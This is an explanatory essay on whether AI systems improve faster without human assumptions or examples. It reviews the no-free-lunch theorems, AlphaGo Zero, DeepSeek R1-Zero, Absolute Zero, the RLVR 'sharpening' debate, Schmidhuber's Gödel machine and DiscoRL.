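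### The no free lunch theorems

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. They assume finite sets of designs and scores. A problem is any assignment of scores to designs. A search method is any rule that uses the designs tested so far and their scores to pick a new design to test. If every problem counts equally, the scores found after a given number of tests have the same distribution under every rule.

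For example, three designs that can each score 0 or 1 give eight possible problems. Whichever design a method tests first, it finds a 1 in four of them. Whichever remaining design it tests second, it finds a 1 in two of the other four problems. Every method therefore finds a 1 within two tests in six of the eight problems. The choice of method makes no difference because one design's score gives no information about another's. On average, moving towards better designs, moving towards worse ones and picking at random all work equally well.

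The AI researcher François Chollet cited this result as proof that general intelligence does not exist when he argued against an intelligence explosion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answers that some systems work well across a very wide range of structured environments. Human brains still work on the Moon, where evolution never tested them, because the Moon has enough in common with the Earth. They would fail in a universe whose future had no describable relation to its past, but nobody has to build AI for such a universe.

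Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) made this reply precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so data with a pattern have low complexity. Nearly all possible data have no pattern, and at most about one random string of bits in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Real data, however, have patterns, which let Goldblum and colleagues use trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets far below the size that random labels would need.

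They also took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small image, and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks predicted well even though their built-in assumptions about images were useless here. A mathematical bound that relies only on the networks' preference for simple solutions accounted for most of that performance. So the very general assumption that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones helps on seemingly unrelated problems. *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) points to a similar regularity in design problems, where related designs tend to have related scores.

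Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that a search method works only as far as it matches the structure of the problems it is used on. Wolpert accepts that real problems are not uniformly distributed, but argues that knowing some structure exists doesn't tell anyone which method to use. Averaged over all possible kinds of structure, all methods perform equally well. Choosing a method by experience also requires an assumption. Researchers usually test several methods on data they have held back and keep the best, but averaged over all possible problems, keeping the worst would work just as well.

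No successful search, then, is strictly free of assumptions. The one that remains is that whatever worked on past problems will tend to work on new ones. This assumption is modest and not especially human, and Wolpert observes that scientists never dispute it. An AI system that optimises itself must rely on it too, but does not need anyone's opinions about chess openings or network layers.

The theorems also leave out two things that matter for the speed of AI progress. Wolpert and Macready count distinct tests but ignore how long each one takes. And in co-evolution, where candidates compete against each other as they do in self-play, some methods can be better than others on average.

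### A worked example

Suppose that one design in 2^18 (about 262,000) is good within the set that human assumptions allow, but only one in 2^30 (about a billion) is good among all designs. Suppose also that one in 2^35 of all designs (about 34 billion) is even better but lies outside the human set. If a program picks designs at random, the expected search times are as follows.

| Search | At a million trials a second | At one trial an hour |
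|---|---|---|
| Good design, human set only | 0.26 seconds | 30 years |
| Good design, all designs | 18 minutes | 122,000 years |
| Better design, all designs | 9.5 hours | 3.9 million years |

The human assumption makes the search for a good design 2^12, or about 4,000, times faster. With fast trials, that saves only 18 minutes, and the search can never find the better design. With hour-long trials, dropping the assumption would be absurd, because the search would take about four million years. Running a million trials at a time would cut that to about four years, but someone would have to pay for a million laboratories.

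Dropping human assumptions helps when trials are fast and need few resources. It primarily raises the limit on what the search can achieve, and it slows the search early on. Here the unrestricted program is behind for about the first nine and a half hours. Its eventual lead is a one-time gain. That gain would lead to a faster rate of improvement only if there were further improvements to find and the program could keep finding them quickly.

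The numbers are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. If the better design were one in 2^55, finding it at a million trials a second would take about 1,100 years. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about Sutton's bitter lesson, arguing that brute-force search fails in practically every domain beyond toy problems, including chess, even when given more computation. Most of the gains have come from searching more efficiently.

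A program can also use a human assumption without excluding any designs. If it draws half its trials from the human set and half from all designs, it takes about half a second to find the good design and 19 hours to find the better one. Each search takes twice as long as it would under the policy that suits it best, but that delay is small compared with a 4,000-fold slowdown or never finding the better design.

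Goldblum and colleagues tried something similar with two image-recognition networks. GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, did well on small datasets but poorly on the large ImageNet dataset. A larger transformer with fewer built-in assumptions about images did the reverse. They combined the two networks' outputs, with a penalty that discouraged relying on the transformer unless it fitted the data better, and the combination did well on both kinds of dataset. The networks differ in size as well as in assumptions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the assumptions. But it suggests that developers can keep human knowledge as a preference that enough data will override.

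### A limit on what intelligence adds

A more intelligent searcher wastes fewer trials than one that picks at random. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, derives a limit on how much time this can save. In his model, a searcher faces a pool of untested ideas, of which a fraction r would bring an improvement. With probability q, the searcher picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r. Its chance of a productive test is therefore q + (1 − q)r. Every test takes the same time, whoever runs it, so the speed advantage of a better searcher is:

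speed-up = [q_high + (1 − q_high)r] / [q_low + (1 − q_low)r]

If an ordinary searcher has q = 0.1 and a superintelligent one has q = 0.9, the speed-up is 1.7 when half the ideas are productive and 6.2 when one in twenty is. As productive ideas become rarer still, the speed-up approaches q_high divided by q_low, which is 9 here, but it can never exceed that ratio, however hard the problem is.

Luuk checked the formula in a simulation with 100 real ideas and varying numbers of useless ones. Some of the real ideas could be tested only after others had succeeded. The times below show how long the searcher took to find every improvement available to it, averaged over 100 runs and measured in units of one fast test.

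| Scenario | Useless ideas per real one | Time per test | Ordinary searcher | Superintelligent searcher | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already in place | 0 | 1 | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| The same, with distractors | 3 | 1 | 98 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Digital research from little knowledge | 9 | 1 | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, with approval delays | 9 | 1 | 146 | 52 | 2.8 |
| Physical research from little knowledge | 9 | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
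| The same, with approval delays | 9 | 100 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The superintelligent searcher takes almost the same time in the first two rows. The speed-up is larger in the second row because the distractors slow the ordinary searcher. Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a sudden takeoff. Intelligence gives a large speed-up only when most ideas are useless, but in the physical sciences such problems also need slow experiments. The delays add proportionally more to the superintelligent searcher's time because it wasted little to begin with.

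He makes an exception for digital work. When tests run at computer speed without delays, a search can be large and full of dead ends and still finish quickly. In the simulation, the superintelligent searcher finishes about 93 times sooner in the digital scenario than in the physical one, mainly because each test is 100 times faster. The exception applies to much of AI research, but not all of it, because a training run that takes months is a slow test even on a computer.

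The limit of 9 comes almost entirely from how Luuk defines intelligence. He keeps q the same however large the pool is, so someone who picks the best of twenty ideas one time in ten would also pick the best of a billion one time in ten. It seems more likely that weaker searchers do worse as problems get harder. If q_low falls towards zero while q_high does not, the ratio has no fixed limit. Luuk's simulation includes a nearly random searcher with q = 0.0009, and the superintelligent searcher beats it by a factor of 82 in the physical scenario without delays. Nobody has measured q for human researchers or for AI systems.

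Because q cannot exceed 1, a searcher that already picks well half the time can at most double its speed by choosing better. In the simulation, a perfect chooser was only 2 to 12 per cent faster than the superintelligent one. So an AI system that improved only its choice among existing ideas would soon run out of gains and could not sustain self-reinforcing growth.

The simulation also fixes the full list of ideas from the start. A success can make further ideas on the list testable, which Luuk regards as a small-scale form of self-improvement, but no searcher can add ideas to the list. All the searchers end up with designs of about the same quality, though they take different amounts of time. The worked example included a better design outside the human set, but this simulation has no equivalent, so its final results cannot show whether removing human assumptions would raise the maximum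 quality a search can reach.

Luuk calls the fixed test time his strongest assumption. A researcher might find a faster test, or one that settles several questions at once. He replies that new test methods need testing too, which is true, but a method needs testing only once and can then save time on every use. He also assumes that each test answers yes or no about a single idea, and argues that richer results would reduce the number of tests only by a constant factor, which isn't true in general. Finding one good design among a million takes about 500,000 tests on average if the designs are tested one at a time. If each test instead shows which half of the remaining designs contains the good one, 20 tests are enough, and the advantage grows with the number of designs.

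One part of the argument still holds despite all these objections. If a discovery requires a hundred month-long tests, each of which depends on the result of the one before, it will take more than eight years at any level of intelligence.

### Assumptions that a system learns for itself

The worked example assumes that the program learns nothing from its failures, which biases it against the claim. Suppose each design consists of 35 yes-or-no choices, and only the combination with every choice right is the better design. If a trial shows only success or failure, random search needs about 2^35 trials. If the score instead rises by one point for each correct choice, a program can start anywhere, change one choice at a time and keep the changes that help, which takes at most 36 trials. At one trial an hour, this search takes at most a day and a half, compared with about 3.9 million years for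 random search.

After each change, this program used its own results to rule out half of the remaining designs, without anyone telling it which to avoid. Real problems are harder because the value of one choice usually depends on others, but a system that learns can still narrow its search this way.

AlphaZero did this on a larger scale. According to Genewein and colleagues, its neural networks guide a search through possible moves, training builds the search results back into the networks, and the improved networks make the next search more efficient. AlphaZero's search therefore strongly favoured some moves over others, but it learned which to favour from its own games. Other systems can also learn parts of the learning method, such as the rule for updating a network's weights.

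Learned restrictions can even fit better than those designers supply. Some designers constrain networks to respond consistently when an image shifts or rotates. Goldblum and colleagues cite a finding that transformers, which lack this constraint, sometimes responded more consistently after training than networks that had it.

Choosing among assumptions can also take little data. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that 20,000 held-back examples are enough to choose among 100 million models and estimate the chosen model's error rate to within 3.4 percentage points, with more than 99 per cent probability. The data required grow only with the logarithm of the number of models. But the procedure still requires enough computation to train and test every model, and Goldblum and colleagues call it impractical.

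A system without human assumptions can therefore do better than blind search, but it has to use trials to form its own assumptions. It also needs scores that show when it is getting closer to a solution. If a trial reveals only complete success or failure, finding the program with 35 choices again requires 34 billion trials, and human knowledge helps a great deal.

A system that learns mainly from human writing may simply adopt human concepts. Genewein and colleagues call this possible obstacle the "abstraction barrier" and argue that a system could get past it only by forming new concepts from raw observations. Silver and Sutton similarly fear that a system that learns mainly from human writing would inherit the errors in it.

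## Experiments that removed human examples

Training the same system with and without human examples can show whether those examples hold it back. DeepMind did this for Go in 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which began with random play and used no human games. DeepMind's stated reasons had little to do with speed. Silver and Hassabis (2017) pointed out in *AlphaGo Zero* that human knowledge can be too expensive or too unreliable to use, or may not exist. The technical paper adds that expert data may limit how well systems trained on it can perform.

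### How AlphaGo Zero learned

The program combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of which player will win. Before each move, the search uses these outputs to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows one line of play, preferring moves that have led to good positions so far, along with moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds the result to a running average for every move in that line. After the last simulation, the program chooses its move according to how many simulations tried each one.

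The search usually picks much stronger moves than the network would by itself, and training makes use of this difference. AlphaGo Zero plays a whole game against itself, using the search for both sides. For each position it stores the search's move probabilities, π, and the eventual result, z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's own move probabilities, p, and its predicted result, v, to reduce this quantity:

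(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong winner, and the second is large when it disagreed with the search. A third, minor term discourages very large weights. If the network gave a move a 10 per cent chance and the search spent 60 per cent of its simulations on it, training raises the 10 per cent towards 60. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which produces better games to learn from. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it if it won more than 55 per cent of them.

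The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After three hours the program was capturing stones greedily, as human beginners do, and by 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later favoured variations that professionals did not know. It learned "ladders" only much later in training, although people learn this capturing pattern very early.

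After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months before beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, running on four of Google's AI chips against AlphaGo Lee's 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, and it won 89 out of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

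### The same network, trained on human games

The 100–0 result is weaker evidence about human examples than it looks, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older network design. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of the design by training different networks on the same set of self-play games. A newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. Merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. The final AlphaGo Zero rated about 1,450 points above AlphaGo Lee, so human improvements to the network design may account for most of the gap.

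As a separate control, DeepMind trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves from human games. It was stronger at first, but the self-play version overtook it within 24 hours and kept improving. The human-trained network was still better at predicting professionals' moves, which suggests that the self-play network had become stronger partly by playing differently from people. This is good evidence that, for one network design in one game, imitating human examples led to a lower peak strength than self-play.

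AlphaGo Zero's success isn't evidence that learning without human data is faster. Silver and colleagues concluded that it takes a few hours longer, and the difference in computation is larger than the difference in hours. If a game lasts about 200 moves, 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move require about 1.6 trillion evaluations by the network, while training processed only 1.4 billion positions. Producing the games therefore took about a thousand times as many evaluations as learning from them. The human-trained network didn't have to produce games because people had already played them. Measured by computation instead of hours, its early lead would have lasted much longer.

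AlphaGo Zero's match against AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing whether a human start does lasting harm. Master used the same kind of network, learning algorithm and search as Zero, and it also improved through self-play after training on human games. But it kept some hand-written features as well, so their effect on the 89–11 result can't be separated from that of the human games.

### What people still supplied

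AlphaGo Zero's developers gave it the exact rules of Go, including which moves are legal, when a game ends and how to score it. The search used these rules as a perfect simulator, computing the position after each move it tried. The developers also chose the search method, took the network design from image recognition, and arranged the input as a 19-by-19 grid to match the board. Rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change how good it is for either player, so they could turn every position into eight training examples.

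The score used in these experiments, a win or a loss, is unusually informative. One side always wins, even when both play at random, so the system can learn from its first games. Self-play also supplies an opponent of about the right strength at every stage.

Two later DeepMind programs showed that the approach could work with less built-in knowledge of each game. AlphaZero, from later in 2017, stopped using rotations and reflections of the board, which don't work for chess or shogi, and learned chess, shogi and Go with a single general algorithm. MuZero (2019) replaced the simulator with a model it had learned of what would follow from a move, although it still received the legal moves in the actual position and the result of each game. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and also learned dozens of Atari video games. Neither program showed that dropping human examples speeds up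 learning or raises the level of play a program can eventually reach, because DeepMind compared AlphaZero mainly with existing programs and MuZero mainly with AlphaZero, not with otherwise identical programs trained on human games.

### Language models without worked solutions

A language model can't start from nothing in the same way. A network that produces random text would almost never solve a mathematics problem, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Developers therefore start with a base model, which has already learned to continue human text, and remove human examples only from later training.

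The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero without the usual step of showing it worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) explains that the researchers suspected human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. It earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in separate marked sections, but its reasoning was otherwise unrestricted.

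Training then compares the attempts with one another. Each attempt gets an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and only correctness counts. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

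R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million attempts. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. The model's answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although nobody had shown it how. Part of the rise came from the developers' decision to double the maximum answer length at step 8,200, when both the score and the length of the answers jumped.

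DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero surpassed counterparts trained conventionally on human demonstrations, which hints that training without them could lead to higher performance. But the score curve compares the model only with earlier versions of itself, so it can't show whether worked solutions would have produced the same gain with less computation. People still supplied the problems, the means of checking the answers, and the enormous amount of text used to train the base model.

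R1-Zero was also awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese in a single piece of reasoning, its output was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and general questions. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek brought examples back. It first trained the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style, then used reinforcement learning, then trained the model on a mix of its own selected outputs and other material. The updated survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts that mix at about 800,000 samples. A final round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and safety.

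DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for the share of its reasoning that was in the intended language. The company tested this human constraint separately and found that it lowered performance slightly, but accepted the loss to make the reasoning readable.

### A model that sets its own problems

R1-Zero still learned from problems that people had collected. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed those too. One language model both proposes problems and solves them, and training improves it at both. All the problems concern short computer programs, so running code in Python can produce the correct answers.

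Take a program that doubles every number in a list and adds up the results. With the input [1, 2, 3], it outputs 12. The system can turn this into several kinds of problem:

- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that would produce it. Any correct input counts, so [6] would do.
- Given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program. Python then tests the answer on further inputs that the solver has not seen.

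Before accepting a proposed problem, the system runs its program and rejects it if it crashes, uses certain risky packages, or gives a different output when run again. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise earns 1 minus the solver's success rate. If the solver succeeds in one attempt out of eight, the proposer earns 0.875, and if it succeeds in seven, the proposer earns 0.125. This favours problems that are hard but possible. Training began from a single example, a program that returns whatever input it receives.

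The best 7-billion-weight version averaged 50.4 per cent on standard coding and mathematics tests, 1.8 points above the best earlier model of that size trained by similar methods on curated problems. Zhao and colleagues present this as an improvement over training on human data, but the two models started from different base models, and the results are more mixed when grouped by base model.

| Starting model | Before training | Best with curated problems | With self-set problems |
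|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 44.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 20.5 | 19.2 |

Training on self-set problems gave clearly better results than training on curated ones when the base model already specialised in code, and slightly worse results with the other two base models. The training runs also differed in length and method, so small gaps mean little. The results show that a model can train on its own problems instead of a curated set and do about as well. They don't show that it can reach a higher level of ability, and Zhao and colleagues did not compare how much the models learned per unit of computation.

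Two other findings bear on whether such training could reinforce itself. Stronger models gained more. Among the coding models, the 3-billion-weight version gained 5.7 points, the 7-billion version 10.2 and the 14-billion version 13.2. However, training the proposer made fairly little difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, their general-purpose model's score fell by just 1.4 points. If growth came mainly from the model getting better at choosing what to practise, one would expect a larger drop.

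In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) found that the problems Absolute Zero proposed got harder as training went on. They also tried a reward from its successor, R-Zero, that favours problems the solver gets right half the time. This reward lowered Absolute Zero's accuracy by 2 per cent, so a rule for choosing problems that helps in one system may not help in another.

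### New ability or more reliable answers?

All of these language models learned from human text before they were trained without human examples. The later training, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), might teach them new ways to solve problems, or it might make them more reliable at using what the text had already taught them. Researchers call the second possibility "sharpening".

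The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first in 50 per cent of its attempts and the second in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 95 per cent of its attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 26 to 47.5 per cent because it solves the first problem more reliably. But its pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 50 per cent, because the base model would almost certainly solve both problems given 256 attempts at each, and the trained model can solve only the first.

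In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with images. In one experiment, they trained a model with 7 billion weights and tested it on 821 competition problems that were not in its training data.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved within 256 attempts (%) |
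|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Given enough attempts, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. A version that other researchers had trained solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model would have been quite likely to produce the trained model's solutions.

A model that makes hundreds of attempts may hit on the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems the models had solved. In one set of 25 problems, the base model reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once on 24, and the trained model did so on 23. Guessing also can't explain the coding results, because an answer has to pass a series of tests.

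They suggest that Go turned out differently because there are vastly more possible texts than possible Go moves, and almost all of those texts are nonsense. The base model's knowledge of human text makes correct answers common enough to reward, which gets learning started. But it also keeps the search close to that text, because attempts that stray far from it nearly always fail, and this may limit what the model can learn.

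The advantage formula makes this worse. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same reward and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problems it cannot solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, regard this as a main reason standard training stays within the base model's limits.

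Having a model set its own problems doesn't obviously remove those limits. Chae and colleagues ran the pass@k test on Absolute Zero and found the same pattern, although the decline at large k was not statistically significant. They argue that the model can't learn solutions that its base model gives no probability. Language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so this limit is practical rather than absolute, but a solution that would turn up once in a trillion attempts is still out of reach.

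Even pure sharpening would be valuable. Where a program can pick out the correct answer, a model that needs 5 attempts instead of 50 solves ten times as many problems on the same chips. In the growth models this counts as a gain in effective compute, but it would be a one-off. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and each left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Better algorithms could close that gap, but further progress would then require a better base model.

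### The replies

Nvidia's ProRL (2025) is the best-known experiment on the other side. Its researchers thought that earlier studies had stopped training too soon, so they trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps on a mix of mathematics, coding, science and logic puzzles, and took steps to keep its answers varied. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original had failed to solve in any number of attempts, and it improved most where the original had been weakest. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities further when given more computation. It is less clear what the result shows about human examples, because the starting model had already learned to reason by imitating outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

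Sharpening may itself lead to new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the fact that a long solution works only if every step is correct. If a model gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it completes a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If training on shorter problems raised its reliability to 95 per cent per step, it would complete the long solution about once in 13 attempts. The model would have learned no new kind of step, but in practice it could solve a problem it could not solve before. On this view, the two sides of the dispute are partly describing the same change.

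Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that the overall decline in pass@256 hides real gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight training attempts, it would almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts, so more practice on that problem can't improve its pass@256. But the practice keeps narrowing the variety of the model's answers, which can stop it from solving other problems. In their main experiment, the last three quarters of training raised pass@1 on two hard tests from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2 to 70.6.

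They also followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but more of the other problems became unsolvable. When they trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests. They used a reward that penalised wrong answers even when every attempt failed, so training could steer the model away from its usual mistakes without a correct solution to reinforce.

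Chen and colleagues built a training method on this idea, but the gains were small. On the 2025 AIME, it raised pass@256 from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, or from 16 problems to 19. On three other tests, the improvement was at most 0.4 points. The experiments used models of about 7 billion weights and one training set.

*Flat-RLVR* (October 2026) found a similar balance of gains and losses. After standard training, a model could no longer solve 6.3 per cent of the problems its base model could solve, but it newly solved 5.4 per cent. *Flat-RLVR* treats the net loss as a symptom of sharpening. However, the gains count against the strongest version of the sharpening view, under which the newly solved share should be close to zero.

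Studies of models' internal activity have also reached conflicting conclusions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was undetectable early in training and clear by the end, and concluded that training had built them from scratch. Bangera and Gupta reached the opposite conclusion in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026). They found that a simple classifier was no better at detecting reasoning mistakes from a model's internal activity late in training than early on. But their 1-billion-weight model had improved only from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent on school-level word problems, so there was little change to find. Its pass@256 also rose, from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. Bangera and Gupta take this as proof that the knowledge was already there, but by the usual reading of pass@k,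 a rise at 256 attempts would suggest that the model had gained some ability.

### Putting a few examples back

Adding more human or machine examples raises the ceiling on what language models can do, which should not happen if the examples set that ceiling. Yue and colleagues compared two models trained from the same base model, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The imitating model beat the base model however many attempts both were allowed.

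Cai and colleagues needed far fewer examples. They found problems barely within a model's reach or just beyond it, and had a teacher provide structured solutions to 20 of them. The model learned from these solutions, then went through ordinary reinforcement learning, and the researchers repeated the cycle three times. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion weights, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

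A few dozen well-chosen examples let the models solve problems they had not solved by themselves. The result in Go was the reverse, probably because the systems differed in how easily they could find their first successes. AlphaGo Zero could get from random play to expert play in small steps, with a winner in every game. A language model that fails all its attempts at a hard problem has no such path, but an example can provide one. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that RLVR mostly sharpens abilities where a model already succeeds, and that new abilities are most likely to appear near the edge of what the model can do.

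Nearly all these experiments used small models, and the strongest systems have since gone well beyond school competitions. Genewein and colleagues list some of these systems' results from 2026, including a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in a form that a computer can check. These systems also learned from human text, but nobody had published the fluid-flow proof before, so that training does not restrict them to answers people have already found. However, no laboratory has published a version trained without human text for comparison.

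## Experiments in which machines designed the learning methods

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but people still wrote the algorithm that turned its own games into better play. People also chose the training methods for R1-Zero and Absolute Zero. Some researchers have tried to automate the design of learning methods too. This matters more for the speed of AI progress than replacing human examples does, because a system that improves learning methods might also improve the method that produced it.

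### Schmidhuber's self-modifying programs

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on this idea since his 1987 diploma thesis. He started from genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by making variants of them and keeping the best. People normally write the rules for making the variants. Schmidhuber (2017) describes the thesis as genetic programming applied to itself, so that each level of evolution breeds the rules that the level below uses. He calls it the first concrete design for recursively self-improving AI. People still have to write the top level, however many levels there are.

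Schmidhuber's later designs removed the levels. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1995) describes a system in which the same program acts, changes itself, and changes the way it makes changes, with no distinction between learning and learning how to learn.

A program that modifies itself needs a way to decide which changes to keep. Schmidhuber's "success-story algorithm" compares the program's overall average reward with its average since each change. Suppose a program has earned 100 points in 1,000 steps, or 0.10 a step. It has averaged 0.13 since a change at step 400 and 0.15 since another at step 800. The averages rise, so the program keeps both changes. If the average since step 800 had been lower than the average since step 400, the program would have undone the later change. In a small simulated world with two agents, two doors and two keys, self-modification of this kind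 cut the time per trial from 300,000 steps to 5,000.

That is a sixtyfold gain, but the rule checks only that each surviving change left the program earning more than before. It does not check whether successive improvements got bigger or came sooner.

### The Gödel machine

A program that keeps whatever has worked so far can keep a change that raises the reward now but blocks a better change later. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that avoids this by rewriting itself only after proving that the rewrite helps.

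The program has two parts that run side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever people know about its environment, and a utility function, for example the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The search works like this:

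1. It generates a possible rewrite together with an attempted proof.
2. The proof has to establish that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is.
3. If the proof succeeds, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its program unchanged, it can keep searching for a better rewrite. So a proof that making a rewrite now is better than leaving the program unchanged also proves that it is better than waiting for anything the current searcher might find later. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

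A rewrite that made a subroutine run twice as fast would be easy to justify, since installing it takes only a moment. Most improvements to AI systems are harder to justify. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI system that writes code. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may hinder the system in another. Proving that it helps would require axioms that predict how a network with billions of weights behaves on tasks it has not seen.

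Even where a proof exists, finding it could take extremely long. The initial searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs. In the simplest case, each extra bit of length halves a program's share. If the right program is 100 bits long, the search may take up to 2^100, or about 10^30, times as long as the program needs to run. At a billion steps a second, that would be some 40 trillion years for a program that finishes in one step. This is consistent with Schmidhuber's guarantee of efficiency because the factor does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would have to use the slow one to find the proof for that replacement.

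The machine also has a limit in principle, which gives it its name. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some real improvements will have no proof. Schmidhuber accepts this, and adds that a realistic machine cannot use any improvement it fails to prove within its time and memory. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible version could not be built until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the best-known systems since then test changes instead of proving that they are improvements.

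Schmidhuber wanted to "eliminate the restrictive need for human effort" as generally as possible, and his design for a learning method is about as free of human input as a design can be. People would still write the axioms and the utility function. The machine may change its utility function only if it proves that the change is better according to the old one, so the original human-written function governs everything that follows.

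### DiscoRL: learning the rule for learning

Every reinforcement learning system needs an update rule, which specifies how to change its network in response to rewards. A common human-written rule trains the network to predict future reward by moving each prediction towards the reward that followed plus the prediction for the next situation. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) replaced the human-written rule with another neural network and used training to set its weights. They published the result, DiscoRL, in *Nature*.

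Each agent in the experiment plays a game. It outputs a probability for every action, as usual, and also two lists of numbers to which nobody has given a meaning. In a conventional system a designer would decide what such outputs should predict. In DiscoRL the learned rule decides. Discovery runs in a loop:

1. A large population of agents plays, each in its own copy of a game.
2. The rule network reads a short stretch of each agent's play, including its outputs, the rewards and whether the game ended. It then produces targets, which are the action probabilities and unnamed numbers that the agent should have had.
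3. Training moves each agent towards its targets.
4. After several such updates, the system measures how much reward the agents now earn, and works out how a small change in the rule's weights would have altered that amount. It then shifts the rule in the direction that would have raised it.

The last step uses the chain rule from calculus to work out how the learning rule affects the reward, multiplying the learning rule's effect on the agent's weights by the effect of those weights on the reward. The method therefore improves a single learning rule gradually, starting from random weights, instead of selecting among rival rules as evolution would.

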